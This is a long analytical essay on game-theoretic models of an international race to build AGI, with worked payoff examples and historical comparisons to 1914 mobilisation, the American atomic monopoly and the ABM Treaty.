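A government can have a reason to race without being certain that a lead in AI would be decisive. How sure it has to be depends on how much racing would improve its chance of winning, how much danger racing would create, and what it expects its rival to do. Game theorists have written several models that quantify these factors. The numbers are illustrative, so the results aren't forecasts, but the models help readers see how much doubt would make restraint sensible.

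### The RAND model

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a single choice that two countries make at the same time, neither knowing what the other has chosen. Each country can develop AGI cautiously, at a baseline pace, or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk.

One of the two countries is certain to get AGI first. That country receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious one still has some chance *x* of being first, but *x* is less than a half. And if either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AI, its misuse to make weapons, or a war between great powers. A country can therefore expect the following:

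| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country is cautious** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Country accelerates** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Whatever the rival does, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*. Being first instead of second is worth *A* − *B*, the prize gap. So the gain from accelerating, which can be called *g*, is

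*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

When the rival is cautious, a country that accelerates gains *g* but causes both countries to lose *c*. When the rival is already accelerating, both countries will lose *c* anyway, so a country that joins in gains *g* with no additional loss.

If *g* is larger than *c*, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both accelerate and end up with the same even chance they would have had if both had been cautious, but they have also created the danger. If *g* is smaller than *c*, the countries are in a coordination game. Each prefers caution if the other is cautious and acceleration if the other accelerates, so mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable.

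Belief in a decisive lead increases the perceived prize gap. A leader who expects the loser to end up disarmed or permanently behind sees a larger gap than one who expects the loser to catch up in a few years.

### How much trust caution requires

Abraham and colleagues show that mutual caution can be stable when *g* is below *c*, but they don't work out how confident each country must be in the other. Their payoffs make this easy to do. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival will be cautious. Accelerating gains it *g* in any case, and adds the cost *c* only if the rival would have been cautious. The government should therefore be cautious when *qc* is greater than *g*, or

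*q* > *g*/*c*

If *g* is only just below *c*, the government has to be almost certain that its rival will show restraint, but if *g* is a tenth of *c*, a little over a 10 per cent chance of restraint is enough.

So a government that comes to doubt the decisive lead needs less trust in its rival to hold back, but it still needs some. As long as coming first is worth more than coming second, *g* is above zero, and a government that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too. Two governments could both disbelieve in a decisive lead and still race because each expected the other to. The trust has to come from something else, such as inspections or a record of kept agreements.

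### A worked example

Suppose *x* is 0.3, so that accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and *c* is 2. Let the prize gap be 40 if the lead turns out to be decisive and 2 if it doesn't. A government that gives the decisive lead a probability *p* expects a gap of 2 + 38*p*, which makes its gain from accelerating

*g* = 0.4 + 7.6*p*

This passes 2 when *p* is about 0.21. Above that, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does.

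| Belief that the lead is decisive (*p*) | Gain from accelerating (*g*) | Chance of rival's caution needed (*g*/*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2 | No amount is enough |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

A government that thinks a decisive lead probably does not exist may therefore still find racing dominant. If it put the probability that such a lead exists at 30 per cent, for instance, it would race even against a rival it fully trusted to be cautious. If it had no idea what its rival would do, and assumed a 50 per cent chance of caution, it would race unless it put the probability of a decisive lead below about 8 per cent.

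With a prize gap of 40, the shared cost of 2 is what a government should assign to a 5% chance of a catastrophe as bad as decisive defeat. A government fully convinced that the lead would be decisive then sees racing as adding 20 percentage points to its chance of winning and 5 points to the chance of that catastrophe, so it races. If it thought racing added more than 20 points to the chance of catastrophe, racing would no longer be dominant, however sure it was about the decisive lead. Racing can never add more than 50 points to a country's chance of winning, so a government that puts the shared cost at more than half the prize gap is always in the coordination game.

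The size of the imagined defeat matters as much as its probability. If the decisive gap is 400 instead of 40, with everything else unchanged, the threshold falls from 0.21 to about 0.02. An adviser who saw only a 5 per cent chance of a decisive lead would still have to recommend racing. If leaders believe that coming second would end their country's independence, ordinary scepticism about a decisive lead isn't enough to make restraint their best choice.

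But anyone who gives that much weight to a small chance of subjugation ought to give the same weight to a small chance of losing control of AI. If losing control is also ten times as bad, *c* rises to 20 and the threshold goes back up to about 0.25. The threshold stays low only if a leader imagines defeat more vividly than loss of control. Some leaders may do so, since conquest is a more familiar disaster.

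### When only one side doubts

Suppose that one government puts the chance of a decisive lead at 50 per cent and the other puts it at zero. The believer accelerates. The doubter sees a prize gap of only 2 and would much rather that neither country raced. But the believer's acceleration has already imposed the shared cost on both, so the doubter gains 0.4 by accelerating too. In the RAND model it therefore races, and its doubt changes neither country's decision.

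This bleak result comes from the assumption that one racer creates all the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the limits of their model and say that countries' strategies would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. Suppose the second racer adds further harm *k*. The doubter then gains *g* − *k* by joining the race and stays out if *k* is larger than *g*. In the worked example, a complete doubter stays out only if *k* is above 0.4, a government with a belief of 10 per cent only if it is above 1.16, and one with a belief of 50 per cent only if it is above 4.2.

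It is hard to say how large *k* would be in reality. It might be large if pressure from a close rival made the leader drop precautions it would otherwise have kept, and small if the leader would have been reckless anyway.

If the doubter stays out, the believer still races, and the believer's chance of being first rises from 50 to 70 per cent. The doubter can accept this because it doesn't think being first matters much. If the doubter is wrong, staying out has made its own decisive defeat more likely.

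A government's best choice also depends on its rival's belief. A rival that sees more than a 21 per cent chance of a decisive first-mover advantage will race whatever it expects the other side to do. A government that puts that chance at 10 per cent will hold back only if it sees at least a 58 per cent chance that its rival will too. It will therefore race if it sees more than a 42 per cent chance that the rival is above the 21 per cent threshold, even though its own belief hasn't changed.

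### Races that last for many rounds

Countries can change their pace over time, so Abraham and colleagues also study a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round. Let *r* be the probability that a round passes without AGI. In such a round, each country's payoff from ordinary AI progress is *C* if both are cautious, *D* if both accelerate, and *F* if it accelerates alone.

If each country has to stick to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual caution is stable when

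(*g* − *c*)(1 − *r*)/*r* < *C* − *F*

The left side is what a country gains from accelerating when AGI arrives, and the right side is what it earns from caution until then. The further away AGI seems, the more these earlier returns matter. In practice, the faster country probably earns more from its products and weapons before AGI arrives, which makes *F* larger than *C* and caution harder to sustain.

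Countries can do better if each can respond to the other. Under a "grim trigger", both are cautious until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Caution then holds if

*c* + (*C* − *D*)*r*/(1 − *r*) > (1 − *r*)*g* + *r*(*F* − *D*)

When the returns along the way are the same at either pace, this condition simplifies to *c* > (1 − *r*)*g*. A side that cheats has only a one-round head start before its rival joins in, so it gains *g* only if AGI arrives in that round, but starting the race brings on all of *c*.

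In the worked example, two governments that are certain the lead is decisive, with a gap of 40, each gain 8 from accelerating, so they race if there is only one round. If there are repeated rounds, each with a 10 per cent chance of producing AGI, accelerating for one round is worth only 0.8, which is less than the cost of 2, and both can hold back. With a gap of 400, the level of belief above which they cannot both hold back rises from about 2 per cent in a single round to about 25 per cent in repeated rounds.

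So even strong believers might restrain themselves if they can quickly detect each other's cheating. If a country could accelerate in secret for three rounds, there would be about a 27 per cent chance of AGI arriving before its rival noticed, and cheating would again be the better choice, even with the smaller gap. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds something similar in a model of two firms that see each other's newest systems only after a delay. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough.

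An intelligence explosion would weaken this kind of restraint because it would concentrate most of the danger of losing in a few rounds, perhaps too few for a country to notice that its rival has sped up. Abraham and colleagues' model omits this effect because it gives every round the same chance of producing AGI. Restraint also fails if each round is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries know which round will be the last, because each will accelerate in that round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

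### When one side's caution makes everyone safer

In the RAND model, a country that holds back alone does nothing to reduce the danger. Holding back alone helps somewhat in several other models, where doubt about a decisive first-mover advantage has a stronger effect.

Most of this literature starts from *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its model, in which several teams of differing ability compete to build a transformative AI, and the risk of disaster depends on how much safety the winner has given up for speed. If the winner builds the AI safely, each loser receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for a loser as a disaster. A government that believes in a decisive lead and regards its rival as hostile has an *e* close to 1.

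Suppose two teams know each other's ability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2 on a scale where full safety sets a team back by 1. If the leader chooses a level of safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing less than *s* − 0.2, so its expected payoff from winning is also less than *s* − 0.2. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The laggard will therefore try to overtake if *s* is more than 0.2/*e*, and the leader can stay ahead only if its safety is no higher than that. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With an enmity of 0.5 it is 60 per cent, and at 0.2 or below the leader can be completely safe without being overtaken.

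In this model, each reduction in the laggard's fear of losing lets the leader be a little more careful, and there is no threshold of belief above which caution drops sharply. Scepticism in the leading country would not help much, because the leader's caution depends on the laggard's fear.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also makes the danger depend on the winner. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, while a state that pauses and still wins never does. The winner's advantage *W* runs from 0, where a safe loss is as good as a safe win, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The paper's formulas give the following results for two evenly matched states with little uncertainty about what it takes to win. Costs are multiples of the value of a safe win.

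| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Cost of catastrophe that makes a state pause if its rival pauses | Cost that makes it pause even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | Any cost | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | Any cost | Any cost |

In the bottom row, a state that sees little advantage in winning pauses on its own, even when its rival is committed to racing. It still has about an 18 per cent chance of winning, and would do so safely, so its pause cuts the overall chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12 per cent. The RAND model leaves out the possibility that a state pausing alone could still win safely, which is why doubt on only one side achieves nothing there.

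Doubt about whether a sprint would succeed has an effect in the same direction. Doubling the model's uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers the values in the top row to about 0.8 and 2.2. But when the states are unevenly matched, the leader may pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on how far the most advanced firm has moved beyond what safety research can handle. When the risk is low, racing is stable but lasting restraint is not. At intermediate levels, both are stable, as in the coordination game. When the risk is high enough, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. The leader gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never slows, because its own lead creates the danger.

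That last result probably doesn't apply to a race for a decisive lead. Fudenberg and Koh think their model might apply to the United States and China, but it has no finish line. A firm that falls behind earns less and can always catch up, which is roughly how a doubter already sees the contest. A believer would object that a leader who slows down for a while might never get the chance to speed up again.

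### The "suicide region"

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In Tan's model, two countries each decide when to deploy an AGI that is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy. With probability *π* the AGI is safe, and the follower gets a share *S* of the value and the leader gets the rest. Otherwise, both countries suffer a ruinous loss *D*.

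Because the follower suffers *D* just as the leader does, *D* cancels out when a country compares leading with following. The country prefers to lead as soon as

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

But deploying the AGI is worth the risk only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*)

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Suppose that deployment costs 1, the AGI has an even chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything. A country will deploy once the AGI is worth 2. If a catastrophe would do 10 in damage, deployment makes sense only once the AGI is worth 12, and if it would do 100, only at 102. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which countries deploy against their own interests, without delaying deployment. Tan infers that even a limited AI disaster would not slow the race as long as the winner still took everything.

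*D* does cancel, as in the right-hand column of the RAND table, because if the rival is going to race anyway, the shared harm is the same whatever a country does. Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way. His conclusion therefore holds only for a country convinced that its rival will deploy if it doesn't. If there is a fair chance that waiting would lead the rival to wait too, *D* doesn't cancel, and a large catastrophe is a strong reason to hold back.

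Tan adds a motive for racing that has little to do with a decisive lead. A country may think its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. This gives it an extra incentive to deploy first, equal to *D* multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety. In the example with a catastrophe of 10, suppose a country gives its own system a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 50 per cent. The difference is worth 1, which cancels the cost of deployment, so the country prefers to deploy first however little the AGI is worth. Here a greater fear of catastrophe speeds up the race. Two governments could stop believing in a decisive lead and still race because each thought the other careless.

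### Uncertainty about the rival

Governments have to guess at each other's beliefs, and several models include a version of this problem. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest to the rule that caution requires trust above *g*/*c*. Each of two firms decides when to permanently stop developing a dangerous technology, and each suspects that the other may be of a type that never stops. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. When it is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A government that firmly believed in a decisive lead would behave much like the type that never stops, so one government's trust in another depends partly on what it thinks the other believes.

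In this model, better monitoring can do harm before it helps. If firms can quickly see whether the other has stopped, each loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, this incentive to wait can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early. Stopping becomes stable again only when monitoring is faster still.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study uncertainty about capabilities instead of character. A related paper on computing prices, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), states that making capabilities public reduces risk except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners nearly guarantees victory. In the RAND model, this exception corresponds to a large prize gap and an *x* close to zero. Openness is therefore most likely to harm governments that believe in a decisive lead and think a sprint would secure it.

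Uncertainty about the technology can also be a reason to wait. Fudenberg and Koh describe a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) in which a race unfolds over time and competitors learn more by waiting. The RAND model leaves out the value of learning, so it probably understates the appeal of caution to a government that expects to understand the risks better in a few years.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers preventive war instead of racing. A lagging state doesn't know whether the leader would use a decisive advantage to destroy its sovereignty. It can attack now and suffer the harm of war, or wait and risk a much greater harm. It waits only if the probability that the leader will turn out to be aggressive is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from losing its sovereignty. If war would do a quarter as much harm as losing its sovereignty,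 the limit is 25 per cent.

As in Powell's model, a state is also less likely to attack if it doubts that the lead would be decisive. If it puts the chance of a decisive lead at 50 per cent, it can tolerate up to a 50 per cent chance that the leader is aggressive. If it puts the chance of a decisive lead below 25 per cent, it has no reason to attack even a leader it is sure is aggressive.

Reassuring someone who firmly believes in a decisive first-mover advantage is much harder. In Patell and Guest's model, a leader can't prove its good intentions by spending money on a gesture, because an aggressive leader would gain even more from avoiding a preventive war and would spend just as readily. A penalty for breaking a promise works only if it is larger than what an aggressive leader would gain from domination, so a more decisive lead requires a larger penalty.

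### Sharing the benefits

Governments could narrow the prize gap without changing anyone's mind about the technology by agreeing that the winner will share its gains. In the RAND model, sharing raises *B*. If the winner pays the loser directly, sharing also lowers *A*, so each unit paid narrows the gap by two units.

In the worked example, a government with a belief of 50 per cent expects a gap of 21, which makes racing dominant. However much the government trusts its rival, caution can be worthwhile only if the gap falls below 10, which requires a promised payment of more than 5.5. A payment of about 8 reduces the gap to 5, and caution is then worthwhile if there is an even chance that the rival will be cautious too. Reducing the speed that a country gains by cutting corners would also make racing less attractive. If *x* rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the gain from accelerating halves, and the belief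 needed to make racing dominant rises from 21 per cent to 47 per cent.

Tan also recommends sharing, along with liability for whoever deploys an unsafe system, but his model requires a much larger share for the follower. With a catastrophe of 10, the follower must receive about 45 per cent of the value for the "suicide region" to close, and with a catastrophe of 100 it must receive almost exactly half. The share must be this large because Tan assumes the rival will deploy anyway, so fear of catastrophe can't deter racing. A policy version of his argument, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, therefore calls for changing the structure of the game instead of relying on trust.

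The obvious weakness is the commitment problem, since a winner that could disarm everyone else could also refuse to pay. Patell and Guest discuss one way around this, in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. They caution that a loss that looks large today might look trivial to a country made rich by AI, and that a country with overwhelming military power might take the chips back.

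Sharing before the race is over avoids part of the problem. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Stafford and Trager (2022) found that a leader may have reason to give a laggard some of its technology if the laggard leaves the race in return. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty made a similar trade, offering civilian technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. The bargain works only if the two are not too close in capability, so it is a more natural offer to a middle power than to China.

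### Assumptions that change the answer

All the thresholds in the worked example assume that leaders multiply probabilities by outcomes, which people often don't do. A leader who treats a 2 per cent chance as zero will stop worrying about a decisive lead long before belief falls to the model's threshold, even when the imagined gap is 400. A leader who plans for the worst case will race on any belief above zero. Doubt could therefore matter much more or much less than the thresholds suggest, depending on how particular leaders handle small risks.

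Abraham and colleagues also give both countries the same beliefs, and say that different beliefs would change the strategies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* leaves differing beliefs about how bad a catastrophe would be to later work. Some of the 2025 and 2026 models described here let the players disagree about whose AI is safer or leave them unsure about each other's character, but none has two governments that disagree about whether the lead would be decisive. Analyzing a race in which only one government doubts this would require extending these models.

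Treating each country as a single player is another simplification. American AI companies would keep competing with each other even if the US government stopped worrying about China. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. The paper's own analysis divides the hurdle that racing developers face into three parts, which come from discounting the future, the hazard they impose on others, and the contest itself. Doubt about whether a lead would be decisive would mainly affect the part that comes from the contest.

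Finally, nearly all the models assume that coming first is better. Abraham and colleagues concede that a fast follower might do better than the leader. If *B* is larger than *A*, *g* is negative, and a country in their model is cautious whatever its rival does and however little it trusts that rival. But a government that relied on a follower's advantage would have to be confident that the leader couldn't shut it out before it finished copying.

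## History: 1914, the American atomic monopoly and mutual vulnerability

The models show what a rational government would do at a given level of belief. Evidence of what real governments have done has to come from earlier technologies that leaders thought might decide a contest between great powers. Nothing in the past closely resembles superintelligence, but three episodes are relevant. Before 1914, many European soldiers thought that whoever attacked would win. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb. From the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other no matter who struck first. The questions in each case are what leaders believed, whether they were right, what the belief led them to do, and what happened when it weakened.

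### The cult of the offensive

In the decades before the First World War, Europe's armies came to believe that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short. According to *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (Van Evera, 1984), every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, said that his army no longer knew any law but the offensive, and even some Belgian officers wanted to attack. Yet repeating rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways helped defenders, as the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had recently shown.

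Some of the reasoning was very poor. Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, tried to prove by arithmetic that better guns favoured the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. Foch did not account for the fact that defenders lying in a trench are harder to hit than attackers walking towards it.

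Van Evera argues that the belief made expansion look both easy and necessary, because if Germany could quickly conquer its neighbours, they could also conquer it. It also made small changes in the balance of forces seem alarming. In the crisis of July 1914, its most immediate effect was pressure to mobilize first, calling up reservists and moving them to the frontier before the other side did.

That pressure depended on officials' beliefs that a lead of one to three days could affect the outcome of the war and that they could hide their preparations for about that long. Joffre warned the French cabinet that each day's delay would cost ten to twelve miles of territory. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, told the Austrians that every hour of delay made things worse because Russia was gaining a head start. Russia began preliminary measures on 25 July, then ordered partial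 mobilization on the 29th and full mobilization on the 30th. In Van Evera's account, these steps spurred Germany and Austria to mobilize too, even though none of them was an attack.

Van Evera admits that direct evidence of motive is scarce. He infers governments' motives from what their officials believed beforehand and from the secrecy of some of their preparations.

In the same issue of *International Security*, Jack Snyder traced the offensive doctrines partly to the armies' own interests. Offensive plans justified large professional forces and kept civilians out of military business, so officers had reasons to like them that were unrelated to firepower. Thirty years later, Snyder's *Better Now Than Later* (2014) asked why every great power on the continent saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war. Powell's model has only one declining state, but if both sides think that time is against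 them, neither wants to wait. Something similar could happen in AI if American officials worried most about China's electricity supply while Chinese officials worried most about American chips.

### What German planners expected

Keir Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, argues that newer evidence contradicts much of this account. He concludes that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, not because they feared that their enemies would move first. In his view, they understood modern warfare, had no bold plan for a quick victory, and knew the war would almost certainly be long and bloody.

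German military leaders disagreed about how long a war would last. According to Stein (2021), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, Alfred von Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor, thought Germany could defeat France within weeks, and both his students and the Prussian war ministry expected a short war. Moltke came to expect a long one and tried to stockpile supplies for it, but the war ministry blocked him. Nobody in the military leadership, however, disputed the need for a powerful offensive at the start. The prospect of a ruinous long war seemed to give them more reason to try to shorten it.

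Moltke's doubts about a quick victory didn't make his plan more cautious, and in one respect they made it more dangerous, because the new plan left diplomats even less time. Since he thought the war might last, he wanted the Netherlands to stay neutral so that Germany could import goods through it during a blockade. His armies then had to pass through a narrower corridor in Belgium, with the fortress of Liège in the way, so he planned to seize it at the very start of the war. Van Evera names the need to strike Liège as one reason why mobilization meant war for Germany.

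Lieber's evidence seriously weakens the claim that Germany went to war because its leaders wrongly expected to win quickly, but it weakens the case for a preventive motive less. Stein notes that the elder Moltke, uncle of the chief of staff in 1914, asked for a preventive war in 1875 and again in 1887, and that Schlieffen asked for one in 1905. By 1910 Russia's rearmament alarmed the General Staff. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, wondered whether it was worth planting trees on his estate near Berlin, since the Russians would be there in a few years anyway. As Powell's model shows, a government can think like this without believing that attacking is easy.

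Fear and ambition are also hard to separate, because a state that fears its neighbours may try to dominate them to be safe. But if Lieber is right that ambition came first, correcting German beliefs about machine guns would not have prevented the war.

The belief in easy conquest faded in the trenches, though the armies went on attacking for years. By the 1930s many British and French leaders believed that a well-prepared defender could hold out for a long time. This probably made them less inclined to start a war. The political scientists Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder have argued that it also encouraged each country to leave stopping Hitler to others, since there seemed to be time. The same belief left Britain and France badly exposed to a rival looking for a way round their defences, and in 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks.

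### The American atomic monopoly

Some American leaders expected the atomic bomb to do more than end the war with Japan. Before becoming secretary of state in July 1945, James Byrnes told President Truman that it might let the United States dictate its own terms at the end of the war. Soon after the country built the bomb, its military planners made an atomic air offensive central to their strategy for fighting the Soviet Union.

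They had very few bombs to do it with. The table compares US Department of Energy figures with a higher series from Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. The Soviet numbers come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a compilation posted by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition.

| Year | United States (Energy Department series) | United States (higher series) | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
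| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |

Even the lower series overstates how ready the early arsenal was. In the spring of 1947 the United States probably had the parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. Two years later, a committee reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

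Sole possession of the bomb was therefore not a decisive strategic advantage, and it brought less influence than Byrnes had hoped. The Soviet Union resisted the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, supported the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States sent bombers to Britain during the blockade, and some officials concluded that atomic diplomacy had worked. But an airlift kept the city supplied. The bomb may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the transport planes, but he may not have wanted another war anyway, having recently come through one that killed more than 20 million of his people.

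Stalin responded to the American lead by racing to build his own bomb. Two weeks after Hiroshima he set up a special committee to run the project, put his security chief Lavrentiy Beria in charge, and gave it priority even though the country was short of food and housing. In public he played the weapon down, telling a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs could frighten people with weak nerves but couldn't decide a war.

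Stalin may have meant what he said. A leader can doubt that a weapon wins wars and still not want to be the only one without it. Either way, anyone who inferred Soviet policy from his remarks would have been badly wrong. Soviet scientists, helped by spies in the American project, ended the four-year American monopoly when they tested a bomb in August 1949, months or years earlier than most American forecasts.

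### Why the United States did not attack

In arguments about AI, the state that is behind usually has the motive for preventive war. After 1945 the Soviet Union had no good way to attack American laboratories, and preventive war appealed instead to people in the leading state, who could see their advantage running out. Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill both favoured forcing a settlement on the Soviet Union while only the West had the bomb.

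In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg found a good deal of similar thinking inside the American government, especially in the air force. The paper covers 1949 to 1954, when the United States had lost its atomic monopoly but was still far ahead. According to a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, Trachtenberg thinks the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars had thought.

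American officials did consider preventive war. *NSC 68* (1950), the National Security Council's review of strategy after the Soviet test, set out four courses: existing policy, isolation, war, and a more rapid build-up of the free world's strength. It recommended the build-up. It estimated that the Soviet Union would have about 200 bombs by mid-1954, and that 100, if delivered, could seriously damage the United States. A later estimate for that year, in CNDP's compilation, is 150 bombs. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether his duty to future generations might require him to start a war at the best moment, but by the end of 1954 his administration had formally rejected preventive war.

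Until about 1949, the simplest reason for the United States not to attack the Soviet Union was that an attack would probably have failed. The Soviet army could have marched into Western Europe while American bombers were still destroying Soviet cities. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them, while the Soviet Union could reach American cities only by sending bombers on one-way missions or smuggling weapons into harbours on merchant ships. By 1953, according to CNDP, the United States had 1,436 warheads and the Soviet Union had 120.

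In Powell's terms, the early 1950s were the most tempting time to attack. The American arsenal had become large enough to do enormous damage, Soviet retaliation would still have been limited, and it was clear that this limit would not last. The harm a war would do to America's allies remained a strong argument against one, but it doesn't fully explain why the United States didn't attack. Many Americans also thought it would be wrong to start a war. When Truman's navy secretary called publicly in 1950 for a war to compel peace, the administration disowned the speech. Officials also thought they could contain the Soviet Union without fighting it, which gave them a tolerable alternative.

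The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its atomic monopoly, which is encouraging evidence about how governments behave when they expect to lose an important advantage. But American leaders expected to become vulnerable, not to be disarmed and ruled by the Soviet Union. A government that believes an AI lead would be decisive expects that worse outcome if a rival gains the lead, and it may think it has no tolerable alternative to attacking.

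Trachtenberg also found that the changing balance affected decisions short of a preventive attack. The Truman administration was cautious about widening the Korean War in the winter of 1950–51, when Western forces were weak, and American officials became more willing to take risks as the build-up took effect.

The competition did not ease after the American monopoly ended in 1949. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to proceed in January 1950, and the American arsenal roughly quadrupled over the next three years, according to the higher series of estimates. American leaders still believed that nuclear superiority was worth having. The case therefore shows what happens when a rival catches up with a state that still believes in the advantage, not what happens when the state stops believing in it.

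### The nuclear revolution and the ABM Treaty

From the 1960s, American and Soviet leaders had good reason to doubt that either side could win a nuclear war. The later Cold War is therefore the closest historical test of whether such doubt eases a security dilemma. Jervis had earlier argued that both sides can feel safe when each has a secure ability to retaliate. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), he built on this point and concluded that military superiority was no longer worth a race or a war. If he was right, two governments that understood their situation should have been able to stop competing for superiority.

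The best evidence for his view is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do almost entirely without missile defences, even though these seemed the obvious way out of mutual vulnerability. Each could protect two sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Each country left itself exposed, which removed a reason for the other to build more missiles.

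The treaty fits the theory of the nuclear revolution better than most of what the two countries did. In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), a study of American nuclear policy from 1969 to 1979, Brendan Green treats it as a possible exception in a decade of negotiations that otherwise did little more than set very high limits.

It is less clear that the two governments signed because they accepted being vulnerable. Neither had a defence that could cope with a large attack, particularly by missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs). They also left MIRVs unrestricted. MIRVs increased the reward for striking first, because one missile with several accurate warheads can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos.

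In a review in Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues' *Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021), the political scientist Charles Glaser cites a report that Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, decided early on to seek limits on missile defences but not on MIRVs, because the Pentagon opposed limiting MIRVs. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, recalled that the military on both sides wanted to keep them. The two governments gave up missile defences, which they doubted would work, and kept MIRVs, which they expected to be useful. This is evidence that doubt about a technology makes restraint easier, but the restraint didn't spread to the rest of the competition.

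### How both sides kept looking for an edge

Green thinks the obvious problem with Jervis's theory is that the superpowers "don't appear to have believed it". The United States invested heavily in counterforce, meaning weapons able to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they could fire. It planned for long nuclear wars and periodically tried to protect its population with missile and civil defences. These policies made little sense if neither side could hope to escape destruction.

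Green argues that mutual vulnerability was more delicate than Jervis supposed. A state that couldn't disarm its rival could still benefit by making the rival doubt that enough of its own weapons would survive. A rival with such doubts might act more cautiously in a crisis or spend its money on protecting missiles. Because technology kept changing, a force that was safe one year might not be safe ten years later. Both governments therefore had reasons to keep competing, even if neither expected a decisive victory.

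Arms control could also be a way to compete. In Green's account, the Soviet Union could produce weapons in great numbers, while the United States was better at making them accurate, so American officials wanted agreements that limited numbers but not technology. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, told his British counterpart that one attraction of cruise missiles was that they would make agreements harder to verify. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) finds a similar pattern in the negotiations for the 1991 START treaty. Both sides appealed to "strategic stability", the idea that neither should be able to gain by striking first, but the treaty reflected the American version and helped tip the nuclear balance against the Soviet Union.

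In a pair of articles published in the 2010s, Green and Austin Long present evidence that the US Navy had become much better at tracking Soviet missile submarines than most outside experts knew. Soviet officials worried about American counterforce, and the Soviet Union responded by changing how its submarines operated and deploying mobile missiles on land. This suggests that the Soviet government thought mutual vulnerability would take effort to maintain.

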